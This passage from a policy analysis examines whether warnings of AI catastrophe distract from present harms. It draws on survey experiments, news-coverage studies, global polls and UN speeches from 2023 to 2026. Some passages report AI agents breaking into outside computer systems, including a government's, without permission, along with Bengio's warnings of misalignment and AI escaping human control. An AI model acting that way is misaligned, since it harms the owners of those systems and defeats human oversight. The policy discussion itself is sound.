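The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms is partly about psychology, and experiments can test that part. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The two University of Zurich political scientists tested whether people who had just read that AI might end humanity cared less about biased algorithms and lost jobs.

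### What the participants read and how they answered

Hoes and Gilardi took real news headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. One group saw five headlines about existential threats, a second saw five about immediate dangers, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. All four groups then rated statements about what AI might do. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each participated only once.

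In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. They later decided that this "capability" question mixed up how likely a problem was with how serious it would be. In Study 2, that May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

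The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Because three or four of these would look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance alone, they corrected their results for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
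| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks rose, though only one rise was statistically significant after the correction. If the headlines had distracted people from these risks, the ratings would have fallen. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

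The one fall, in Study 2, was the largest change in the table and came from the only study with British participants, so it is harder to dismiss than the paper's title suggests. Study 3 did not reproduce it but recruited only Americans, so British readers might have reacted differently, though chance is the simpler explanation. The reported p-value implies that the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A large distraction effect among Americans is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

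The experiments also exposed people to only five headlines in one sitting. This moved their view of existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is little evidence of how hearing such warnings for years would affect them. The participants read the headlines in 2024, two years before the July 2026 breakout.

### Reactions to the experiments

Gilardi concluded that public discussion of AI "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had earlier accepted the distraction argument, said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on the paper, reproduces his comments. Narayanan distinguished the distraction of individuals, which the experiments tested, from the distraction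 of the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, which they did not. He thought the coalitions had not been distracted either. He believed that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, although they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

The blogger has the opposite complaint about Washington. He or she believes that campaigns about bias have made the word "safety" so unwelcome that it is hard to get officials to listen to warnings of extinction, although they engage willingly once somebody explains the concern. This is one observer's impression. A reader of the post pointed out that the paper doesn't rule out the reverse effect, in which concern about present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate dangers, and Hoes and Gilardi have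 published their data, so somebody could check.

Another reader suggested that the finding holds for people with a passing interest in AI, but that committed members of each camp do dismiss the other. That seems plausible, and it matters for the UN because committed people write the briefings that diplomats read.

A test by campaigners suggests that warnings of extinction draw little public attention away from other AI risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed messages about AI to 1,063 people, who were moved least by those about existential risk and most by those about jobs and children. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI rules, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. The result gives people who fear catastrophe a self-interested reason to campaign on present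 harms as well.

### What newspapers covered

Critics of the catastrophe framing also say that it dominates public debate in the press. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with about 1.2 million articles that mentioned AI and kept those from national outlets that had a political rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Most of these were behind paywalls or dead links, which left 42,853 articles whose text they could read.

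GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each harm they mentioned, producing 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, with almost perfect agreement, and used the results to check GPT-4o before it sorted the rest. They kept only the six categories that GPT-4o recognised reasonably well.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
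|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Mental health, over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, emissions | 1.9% |

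Existential risk appeared in about one article in fourteen, and discrimination alone appeared in nearly twice as many. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the categories don't match the framings that diplomats use. Allaham and colleagues put help with building chemical or biological weapons under content safety, although mass-casualty misuse belongs to the catastrophe framing. They also counted a loss of human control over the financial system as a societal risk. In the sample that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the harms into a plainly wrong category. This makes the order of the smaller categories uncertain, but the larger ones would still lead.

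Allaham and colleagues compared six regions rather than individual countries. Of the six, African outlets gave the largest share to societal risks, 55.6 per cent, and the smallest to existential risks. Existential risks had their highest share, 9 per cent, in Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7 per cent in North America. This mildly supports the assumption that poorer countries talk about present harm, but the regional differences are small compared with the similarities. In all six regions, societal risks had the largest share and legal and rights-related risks the second largest.

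An outlet's political leaning made more difference in some regions. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8 per cent. In Oceania the right-leaning share reached 23.1 per cent, though Allaham and colleagues sampled few such outlets there. Left-leaning European outlets covered legal and rights-related risks in more than half of their articles, perhaps because the EU was debating its AI Act.

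The study's biggest limitation on the question of crowding out is that its figures combine all the months, though the period includes the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the extinction statement of May 2023. If coverage of discrimination had fallen as coverage of extinction rose, these totals would not show it. The sample also leaves out Latin America and everything published in French, Arabic, Portuguese or Swahili. A count of articles cannot show which ones ministers read, and one front-page interview about extinction may have more influence than fifty short reports about privacy.

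### Worries in countries with most of the votes

Most of the General Assembly's votes belong to countries that the experiments did not cover. The most useful survey for those countries is a 2026 poll by Public First, a British research firm, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that losing jobs, losing control of advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears. Many respondents described AI "taking control". The published account does not break these fears down by country, so most of the worry about control could have come from Canadians and most of the worry about jobs from Indians.

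Even with such a breakdown, percentages would not show whether the same people held both fears. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools results from several pollsters, puts concern about superintelligence and loss of control at 61.6 per cent, across 12 questions in 10 countries. It puts concern about AI displacing jobs at 42.3 per cent, but from only three questions in two countries. The two figures add up to 103.9 per cent, so if the same people had answered both sets of questions, at least 3.9 per cent of them would have to hold both worries, and as many as 42.3 per cent (everyone worried about jobs) could.

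Hoes and Gilardi come closer to an answer, because everyone in Study 3 rated every statement. Answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct clusters, meaning that people treat them as different subjects, though someone can still worry a great deal about both. Concern about immediate harms rose slightly among people who read about extinction, and the rise was significant in Study 1. This suggests that the two worries reinforce each other slightly, at least in the United States.

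In many poorer countries the public is more hopeful than afraid. Public First found the most optimism about AI's effect on society in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that people in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks, even after allowing for age and education. In a 2026 survey of young people in ten African and Asian countries, reported by the technology site Stuff, nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve education for them.

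The division between rich and poor countries is not neat, though. Lippert and colleagues (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describe a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. A summary of the Pew results by the Russian news agency APN gives figures for individual countries:

- In Brazil 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in the United States.
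- In Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh, more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. So it was in South Korea, a rich country where 76 per cent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created.
- Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, by 27 per cent to 26.
- In every country, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it.

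Brazilians look worried in the Pew survey and hopeful in the Public First poll partly because Pew asked how people felt about AI entering daily life, while Public First asked whether it would make society better or worse. A government could quote either result. The worry about inequality is the most useful finding for a diplomat because it appears everywhere, but it supports demands for access to AI at least as well as it supports rules against discrimination.

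Surveys that ask directly about extinction come mostly from rich countries. In September 2026 Politico polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each country rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as at least moderate, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. Nobody can reliably compare these results with opinion in, say, Kenya. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI exist yet, partly because people in some countries know little about it and may find the questions confusing. Gallup is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries.

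### From survey answers to a diplomat's diary

A survey participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but the only AI diplomat in a small mission has to choose between meetings. One risk can therefore crowd out the other in diplomacy even where a survey shows no crowding out. Suppose a diplomat rates the importance of bias at 8 and of loss of control at 7, and attends the meeting on bias. After a month of alarming news, the ratings are 8.5 and 9. An experiment would show no distraction, because both concerns have grown, but the diplomat now goes to the meeting on loss of control.

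Limited resources constrain some governments, and Zambia has given them as a reason for abstaining in a UN vote. The experiments are still relevant because they rule out the simplest way catastrophe talk could do harm, which is by persuading people that bias doesn't matter. A diplomat who skips a meeting on discrimination for lack of time may still vote for the resulting resolution, while one who has stopped caring about discrimination might not.

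Surveys that make people choose between risks come closer to the diplomat's problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 international experts picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each area about 12.5 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities, all above 21 per cent. Neither camp's concerns crowded out the other's, even with only three choices. But experts picking three topics have more freedom than an official who must attend whatever the UN has scheduled.

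*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the whole debate, concludes that the Zurich experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Evidence about institutions would need careful interpretation, because two trends can coincide without one causing the other. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction drove investment in AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the launch of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

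Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, counted the benefits and risks discussed in the reports of 18 committees that American states had set up to examine AI. The committees gave more weight to benefits, and often discussed risks briefly and vaguely. More than half of Americans in the Pew survey, however, were more concerned than excited about AI, so a survey of citizens may be a poor guide to what their officials attend to. Counting which UN meetings small missions attended before and after the July 2026 breakout, and examining what they said there, would test the competition argument far more directly than another survey.

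## What leaders said about AI in the General Assembly, 2023 to 2026

Every September, each state sends a leader or minister to the UN General Assembly's General Debate to speak for about fifteen minutes on any subject. A government with one AI diplomat has the same chance to speak as the United States, and small missions don't have to choose between meetings. However, a prime minister has to fit war, debt, climate change and AI into one speech. Speeches don't commit governments to anything, so mentioning both AI's present harms and AI catastrophe is the weakest test of a coalition. They do show what governments thought worth saying in public.

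### From five mentions to 128

Leaders rarely mentioned AI before 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres recalled in 2023 that when he raised it in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. Five delegations spoke about AI in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At least 24 did in 2023, including the United States, China, Somalia and Nicaragua. In September 2026, 128 of 194 did.

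The figures for 2022 and 2026 come from the closing speech of the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, as reported in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a republished UN News article. Rahman added that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights. In 2023, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, had told the Assembly that few people were focusing on AI because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen". The later figures can't confirm that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, because a speech may cover both and the number of leaders who mention the climate may not have fallen.

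A count of mentions also does not show how much speakers said about AI or how they framed the risk. In 2023 Canada's ambassador named AI in a short list of things that worried Canadians, while Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, spoke about it at length, but each counts once. President Trump and President Lula of Brazil also count once each for 2026, though Trump rejected international control of AI and Lula demanded regulation.

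According to Global Issues, questions of "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent in 2026. These terms correspond only loosely to the catastrophe, present-harm and access framings, respectively. "Control" can mean human authority over machines, but Rahman also warned about a handful of countries and companies controlling the technology, which is a complaint about access.

The language about AI has become more alarmed. UN Geneva's summary of the 2023 speeches, *General Debate ends with UN focused on challenges ahead* (2023), called climate change an "existential threat" and AI a problem of misuse. Days before the 2026 session, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. His list includes both a fear about the future and an injustice that already exists,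 but it does not explain how the two are connected.

### 2023: speeches after the extinction statement

The 2023 debate opened less than four months after the extinction statement, and Dowden read it aloud to the Assembly. He said the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, warned that self-taught machines "could eventually control humans".

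Both men raised present harms as well. Dowden talked about criminals who fooled voters with fake videos and states that used AI to suppress their own people. Netanyahu's list of perils included lost jobs, crime and the manipulation of minds. Both also wanted their countries to benefit from AI. Dowden was promoting the summit that Britain would host at Bletchley Park that November, and he said that nobody could hold back the tide. Netanyahu claimed a place for Israel among the few nations leading AI's development.

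The United States and China, the two countries with frontier labs, spoke about AI quite differently. President Biden promised to work even with competitors to protect Americans from AI's "most profound risk", and he asked that new technologies not become "weapons of oppression". China's speaker described no danger. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for a framework that respected the "governance principles and practices of all countries". Such a framework would leave each government free to regulate AI at home much as it liked.

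Chile, a middle power, gave the clearest account of a present harm. Gabriel Boric, then its president, told the Assembly that a mother had gone to the police a few hours earlier because boys at her daughter's school had used AI to make pornographic images of the girl. He asked for an ethical framework based on human rights. South Korea supported a new international organisation under the UN, and Spain offered to host the headquarters of a future AI agency.

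Members of the Non-Aligned Movement raised different concerns about AI. Indonesia asked for access to safe digital technology. Nicaragua demanded a full share of scientific advances for the peoples whose blood and resources had made them possible. Somalia's prime minister said that AI posed "new and terrifying threats" without naming any. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the most detailed argument in the group, saying that AI-enabled weapons would leave leaders less time to decide and so raise the risk that nuclear-armed states would stumble into war. He also asked for a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, so at least one non-aligned state was already raising both catastrophic risk and unequal access in 2023.

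The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church and takes part in the debate as an observer, discussed AI in terms of dignity. Archbishop Paul Gallagher warned against discriminatory uses of AI that hurt the most fragile people. He said nobody should leave "the decision about someone's life and future" to an algorithm, whether in daily life or in autonomous weapons. He also supported an international organisation for AI that would help states exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. His speech covered present harm and access but not loss of control, though such an organisation could also inspect dangerous systems.

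Some leaders thought the alarm was excessive. Malta's speaker asked governments to use AI for the common good and "not fear it as a coming catastrophe". Guterres described both future and present dangers in one speech. He said that generative AI might lead people into more danger than they could control, but added that "many of the dangers of digital technology are not looming. They are here." His examples were the digital divide, online hatred and mass surveillance.

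### 2025: institutions to welcome or reject

By the 2025 debate the Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so speakers could praise or oppose specific bodies. They could also cite a 2024 UN report. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, the report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one. A government excluded from every initiative could reasonably demand a seat before discussing which risks mattered most.

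In his 2025 speech, President Trump proposed an AI system to check whether states were obeying the Biological Weapons Convention. He treated AI mainly as a defence against mass killing, though he conceded that it could be dangerous. In the Security Council the same week, the United States opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China supported the new UN bodies, calling them "important platforms". BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* adds that China presented itself as a leading voice of the Global South and argued that technology giants and wealthy states should not run AI governance.

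South Korea's new president, Lee Jae Myung, argued for "AI for all", a message about access. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, came closest to joining present harm with catastrophe. He said AI had made the current arms race the most destructive in history, and he compared the urgency of rules for AI in weapons to that of stopping nuclear proliferation. Drones were already killing Ukrainians, so he could describe the disaster he feared as a larger version of one that had begun.

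### September 2026: the call for a greater say

Developing states pressed hardest in 2026 for a part in writing the rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for developing and using AI, Jahangir and Hendrix report. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and supported the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for capacity-building. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, said almost the same thing about the divide and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. In the Security Council, Congo's foreign minister complained that others treated developing countries as "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News.

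Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which Suminwa linked to the infrastructure that AI needs. Lamola wanted more of Africa's ore processed on the continent. Minerals are among the few things that poorer countries could trade for a concession on AI, but the two leaders tied them to investment and industry. Nobody has yet proposed in an Assembly speech to trade cobalt for an independent regulator or for limits on frontier models.

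Mottley gave the most useful version of the demand. She said that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her reasoning is that anyone a technology can hurt should help decide how people use it. This applies equally to a biased welfare system and to a frontier model that escapes human control, so a state can accept it whichever of the two it fears. Barbados also offered to host a meeting of the Scientific Panel that November.

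In her argument, access also covers two different demands. Governments that want more computing power and newer models may lose if frontier development slows down, while those that want a vote on the rules lose nothing from a slowdown they helped to design. This makes the second group much more natural partners for states that fear catastrophe.

Not every developing country wanted more rules. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, acknowledged that people could use AI "to wage war", but he refused to surrender to "paranoia" and gave more weight to AI's potential benefits for health, schools, farms and the economy. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that AI would feature in India's partnerships with the Global South.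 Milei wanted to attract the technology companies that Lula, in neighbouring Brazil, wanted to restrain, although both countries belong to the Group of 77 or are close to it in these debates.

### Pakistan's condition on pacing

Pakistan made the most careful attempt to combine a safety measure and an access demand in one position, and it did so in the Security Council. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, gave the warning about pacing and "gatekeeping" on 23 September, at the briefing on frontier AI that France convened. When Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif addressed the General Debate two days later, his main subjects were the Strait of Hormuz, river water, Kashmir, militants in Afghanistan and Gaza, according to Geo News' *Five key takeaways from PM Shehbaz's UNGA speech* (2026). Pakistan therefore saved its AI policy for a specialist meeting and used its general speech for the disputes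 that matter most to its voters.

The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that Dar welcomed the recognition that no company or country could manage the risks alone and that competition was driving a race nobody could win safely. Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, so "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide how to manage them. If they did, existing divides would grow and the safety agenda would become a strategy of technological exclusion. He wanted universal UN forums to handle the whole subject.

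Whether Dar is right depends on how states design the slowdown. If governments required a licence to train any model above a certain size, and only the existing laboratories could afford the tests, a Pakistani company would stay behind permanently while the leaders went on selling it their products. A laboratory could also slow its public releases but keep its strongest models for its own staff and home government. If governments instead set one ceiling for everybody, and the leaders had already reached it, newcomers could catch up while the leaders waited, which would narrow the divide. Dar's warning is best understood as a condition on support. Negotiators could try to meet it, and they have something more specific to work with than they do in Shettima's refusal.

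Dar asked states to avoid fragmentation and keep AI governance in universal UN forums, but at the same meeting he said that Pakistan would become a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative. Although a second organisation might give Pakistan more influence, it would also divide the discussion he wanted to keep together.

### What middle powers asked for

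Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made the most ambitious legal request of the week. He said a common international legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged governments to speed up work on a UN convention. Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish news report, confirms that he meant a treaty and says he spoke about the risks AI creates. His call did not commit Türkiye to any one view of those risks.

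That openness could help a coalition at the start. The 1992 climate convention began with general duties, and governments added details in later agreements. An AI convention could work the same way, with one protocol on discrimination and surveillance and another on testing frontier models. The coalition would be at risk when states chose which protocols to join. If developing countries ratified one and European countries ratified the other, each concern would have its own treaty, and the two groups would share only the convention's general terms.

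South Korea's Lee proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone would gain from AI through health care, social security, work, housing and culture. A Global AI Hub would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities. He warned that the technology would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it", according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in People's Daily. His predecessor's 2023 speech focused on a new organisation and a forum for governing AI. South Korea's emphasis changed with its president, much as America's did between Biden and Trump, so it is risky to assume that a country's framing of AI is permanent.

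Lula accused a few technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, and said that failing to tackle the regulation of AI and big technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission". Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, preferred to build on existing voluntary rules. She pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for generative AI, and promised that Japan would host an AI summit.

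The middle powers that stayed closest to the catastrophe framing acted outside the debate. On 21 September, the day before the debate opened, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In it, they asked for tests before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of whether to create an international institution. Norway's government said that 22 leaders supported the call at launch. That is a small group compared with the 128 delegations that mentioned AI.

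### The frontier-lab countries

President Trump called AI "super intelligence" in 2026 and refused to join any "globalist scheme" for controlling it, People's Daily reports. He said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," but also promised to watch the technology closely and to lead safely and responsibly. People who fear an AI catastrophe often use the word "superintelligence" for what they fear, but Trump used it as a boast, so a search of the speeches for that word would wrongly group him with them.

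China's public position has hardly changed since 2023. China still calls for governance centred on the UN and, increasingly, for an equal share in the benefits of AI, as its ambassador did in May 2026. Chinese leaders gain from this position because it appeals to the Group of 77 and requires nothing specific of Chinese laboratories.

Speeches can also leave out what the two governments do in private. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China in the same week. A government may reject global rules in a speech and still accept a bilateral arrangement about accidents.

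### Eight statements, coded

Coding, in this sense, means sorting statements by a fixed rule so that another reader can check the result. The table applies such a rule to the passages on AI that Jahangir and Hendrix and People's Daily quoted or summarised from eight speeches in the 2026 General Debate. Pakistan is missing because Dar spoke in the Security Council. The rule has four parts:

- Present harm: the speaker names an injury that AI is causing now. A general reference to "risks" or ethics does not count.
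- Access: the speaker asks for a share of AI's benefits, tools or skills, or for a say in the rules, or objects that a few countries or companies hold them.
- Catastrophe: the speaker names loss of control or misuse that could kill on a large scale.
- Instrument: the international text, body or fund that the speaker supports, if any.

| Speaker | Present harm | Access | Catastrophe | Instrument |
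|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lula, Brazil | No | Yes | No | Regulation, in no stated form |
| Lee, South Korea | No | Yes | No | A Global AI Hub |
| Erdoğan, Türkiye | No | No | No | A UN convention on AI |
| Mottley, Barbados | No | Yes | No | Rules open to every state, in no stated form |
| Suminwa, DR Congo | No | Yes | No | The Global Dialogue and a capacity-building fund |
| Lamola, South Africa | No | Yes | No | None named |
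| Shettima, Nigeria | No | Borderline | No | None named |
| Trump, United States | No | No | No | None; rejects international control |

Five of the eight statements clearly use the access framing. Shettima's is borderline because he defended his country's claim to the technology but did not ask for a share of it. None of the eight mentions a present harm or a catastrophe, so none meets the first test of a coalition, which is that a government voices both concerns.

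Looser coding could change a few entries. Lula's "race with no ethical boundaries" might count as present harm, and Shettima's remark about war might count as either present harm or catastrophe. Even then, no speaker would have voiced both concerns unless Shettima's remark were counted as both.

The sample has serious limits. Journalists picked these passages because they were about who should govern AI, which favours the access column. A "No" means only that the quoted passage lacks the framing, and the speaker may have used it elsewhere in the speech. In 2023, for example, Dowden and Netanyahu warned of catastrophe in long passages that a one-line quotation could easily have left out.

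Eight speeches are also a small share of 128. If 32 of the 128 speakers, one in four, had warned of catastrophe, a random draw of eight speeches would still miss all 32 about 9 per cent of the time. These eight were not drawn at random but chosen to include speakers from several groups. Nobody can estimate from them what share of the Assembly feared loss of control.

A small sample can refute a claim about all members of a group, because one counterexample is enough. Lamola and Shettima both spoke for large African states in the Non-Aligned Movement, but Lamola wanted Africa to help make the rules, while Shettima mostly resisted the case for caution. Among the middle powers, Erdoğan wanted a treaty and Lee wanted a hub to spread benefits. The table also shows that a leader can propose a strong instrument without framing the problem clearly. Erdoğan asked for the most binding text but did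 not name a harm, whereas Suminwa complained about unequal access and proposed a fund to address it.

### Whether the 2026 breaches changed what developing states said

During 2026, AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission, including at least one government's. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed AI's prominence at the UN to such incidents and to warnings from company insiders. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News said leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America had voiced growing concern after several safety breaches. On the eve of the debate, an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *World leaders meet at UN* (2026), mentioned fear of runaway AI alongside the climate shocks and rising prices that were already hurting hundreds of millions of people.

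The leaders' words support this explanation less strongly. Jahangir and Hendrix quote eleven leaders and ministers from countries other than China and the Western AI powers, and none of them cites a breach in those quotations. Only Milei mentions AI agents, and he does so while offering their operators limited liability.

Most of the demands were also older than the breaches. Lula told the Assembly in 2024 that a few people and companies, in even fewer countries, were concentrating control of AI. Indonesia and Nicaragua asked for a share of the technology in 2023. Mottley also wanted a regulatory framework that year, because she feared fake news would destroy democracy. In 2026 she emphasized every state's right to shape the rules, which was a change, but the new Global Dialogue explains it at least as well as a breach does.

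Pakistan offers the best evidence for an effect. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly" and asked for a ban on applications without meaningful human control. A year later, Dar repeated the complaint about monopoly and added that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously. Even conditional support for pacing is a concession to people who fear catastrophe. Some of the change probably came from the setting, though, since the 2025 meeting covered AI and international security in general, while France had built the 2026 meeting around frontier risk. Calls for pacing had also come from inside the industry, so Dar may have been responding to those rather than to the breaches.

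The rise in mentions is equally hard to attribute to the breaches. The number of delegations that spoke about AI had already grown from five to at least 24 by September 2023, long before any agent breached a system. Without a comparable count for 2025, nobody can say how much of the remaining increase came in the last year.

The breaches probably strengthened developing states' bargaining position. They made rich governments more anxious to have rules on frontier AI, which look more legitimate with the support of countries that don't develop it. Developing states could therefore repeat an old demand to governments that now had more reason to listen. The Finnish and Norwegian call is a practical test of this, because its sponsors want an international institution and Mottley, Dar and Suminwa have each described the terms on which they might join one.

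## What the Security Council heard, 2023 to 2026

Speeches at Security Council meetings on AI show much more clearly than General Debate speeches which risks a government connects. Each Council member devotes a whole statement to AI, while a leader in the General Debate can cover it in one sentence. The Council held four high-level meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Its presidency rotates monthly, and each time the country holding it proposed the topic and invited the speakers.

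| Date | Convener | Briefers | Main risks raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Disinformation, repression, extinction |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun (Meta); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Weapons beyond human control |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Autonomous weapons, concentrated power, unequal access |
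| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Loss of control, mass-casualty misuse |

### The first three meetings

Britain convened the Council seven weeks after the 2023 extinction statement. Guterres said that generative AI could be a defining moment for hate speech and disinformation, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Zeng Yi warned of human extinction and suggested a Council working group on both near-term and long-term challenges, which the Council never set up.

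At the Security Council's first meeting on AI risks, China raised a worry about control and the United States raised a present harm, which is not how the two frontier-lab countries are commonly assumed to divide. China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

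The Biden administration convened the second meeting in its last full month in office. Guterres said that AI was developing faster than people could govern it and that it threatened human control over weapons. Russia objected to Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. LeCun, one of the two outside briefers, is among the best-known sceptics of extinction warnings, so the Council had heard from both sides of that dispute by the end of 2024.

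South Korea, an elected member, convened the third meeting, and its president chaired it. Choi told members that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and that these models work badly in many languages other than English, which shuts out whole communities. She wanted smaller models that need less data, and computing power that universities and poorer countries could share.

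Bengio named three risks that year: concentration of power, malicious use and misalignment, in which a system's behaviour departs from what people intend or the law allows. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he treated misalignment as a harm that had already begun, citing chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises. He said that if capabilities kept growing without scientific guarantees of safety, AI could one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control. On this account, both the present harm and the possible catastrophe arise because nobody yet knows how to make these systems behave reliably.

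None of the fifteen Council members drew the link as directly. A government could also accept the link and still see no reason for pacing, since lawsuits and product safety rules might protect chatbot users without limits on frontier models.

### Why France called the company heads to New York

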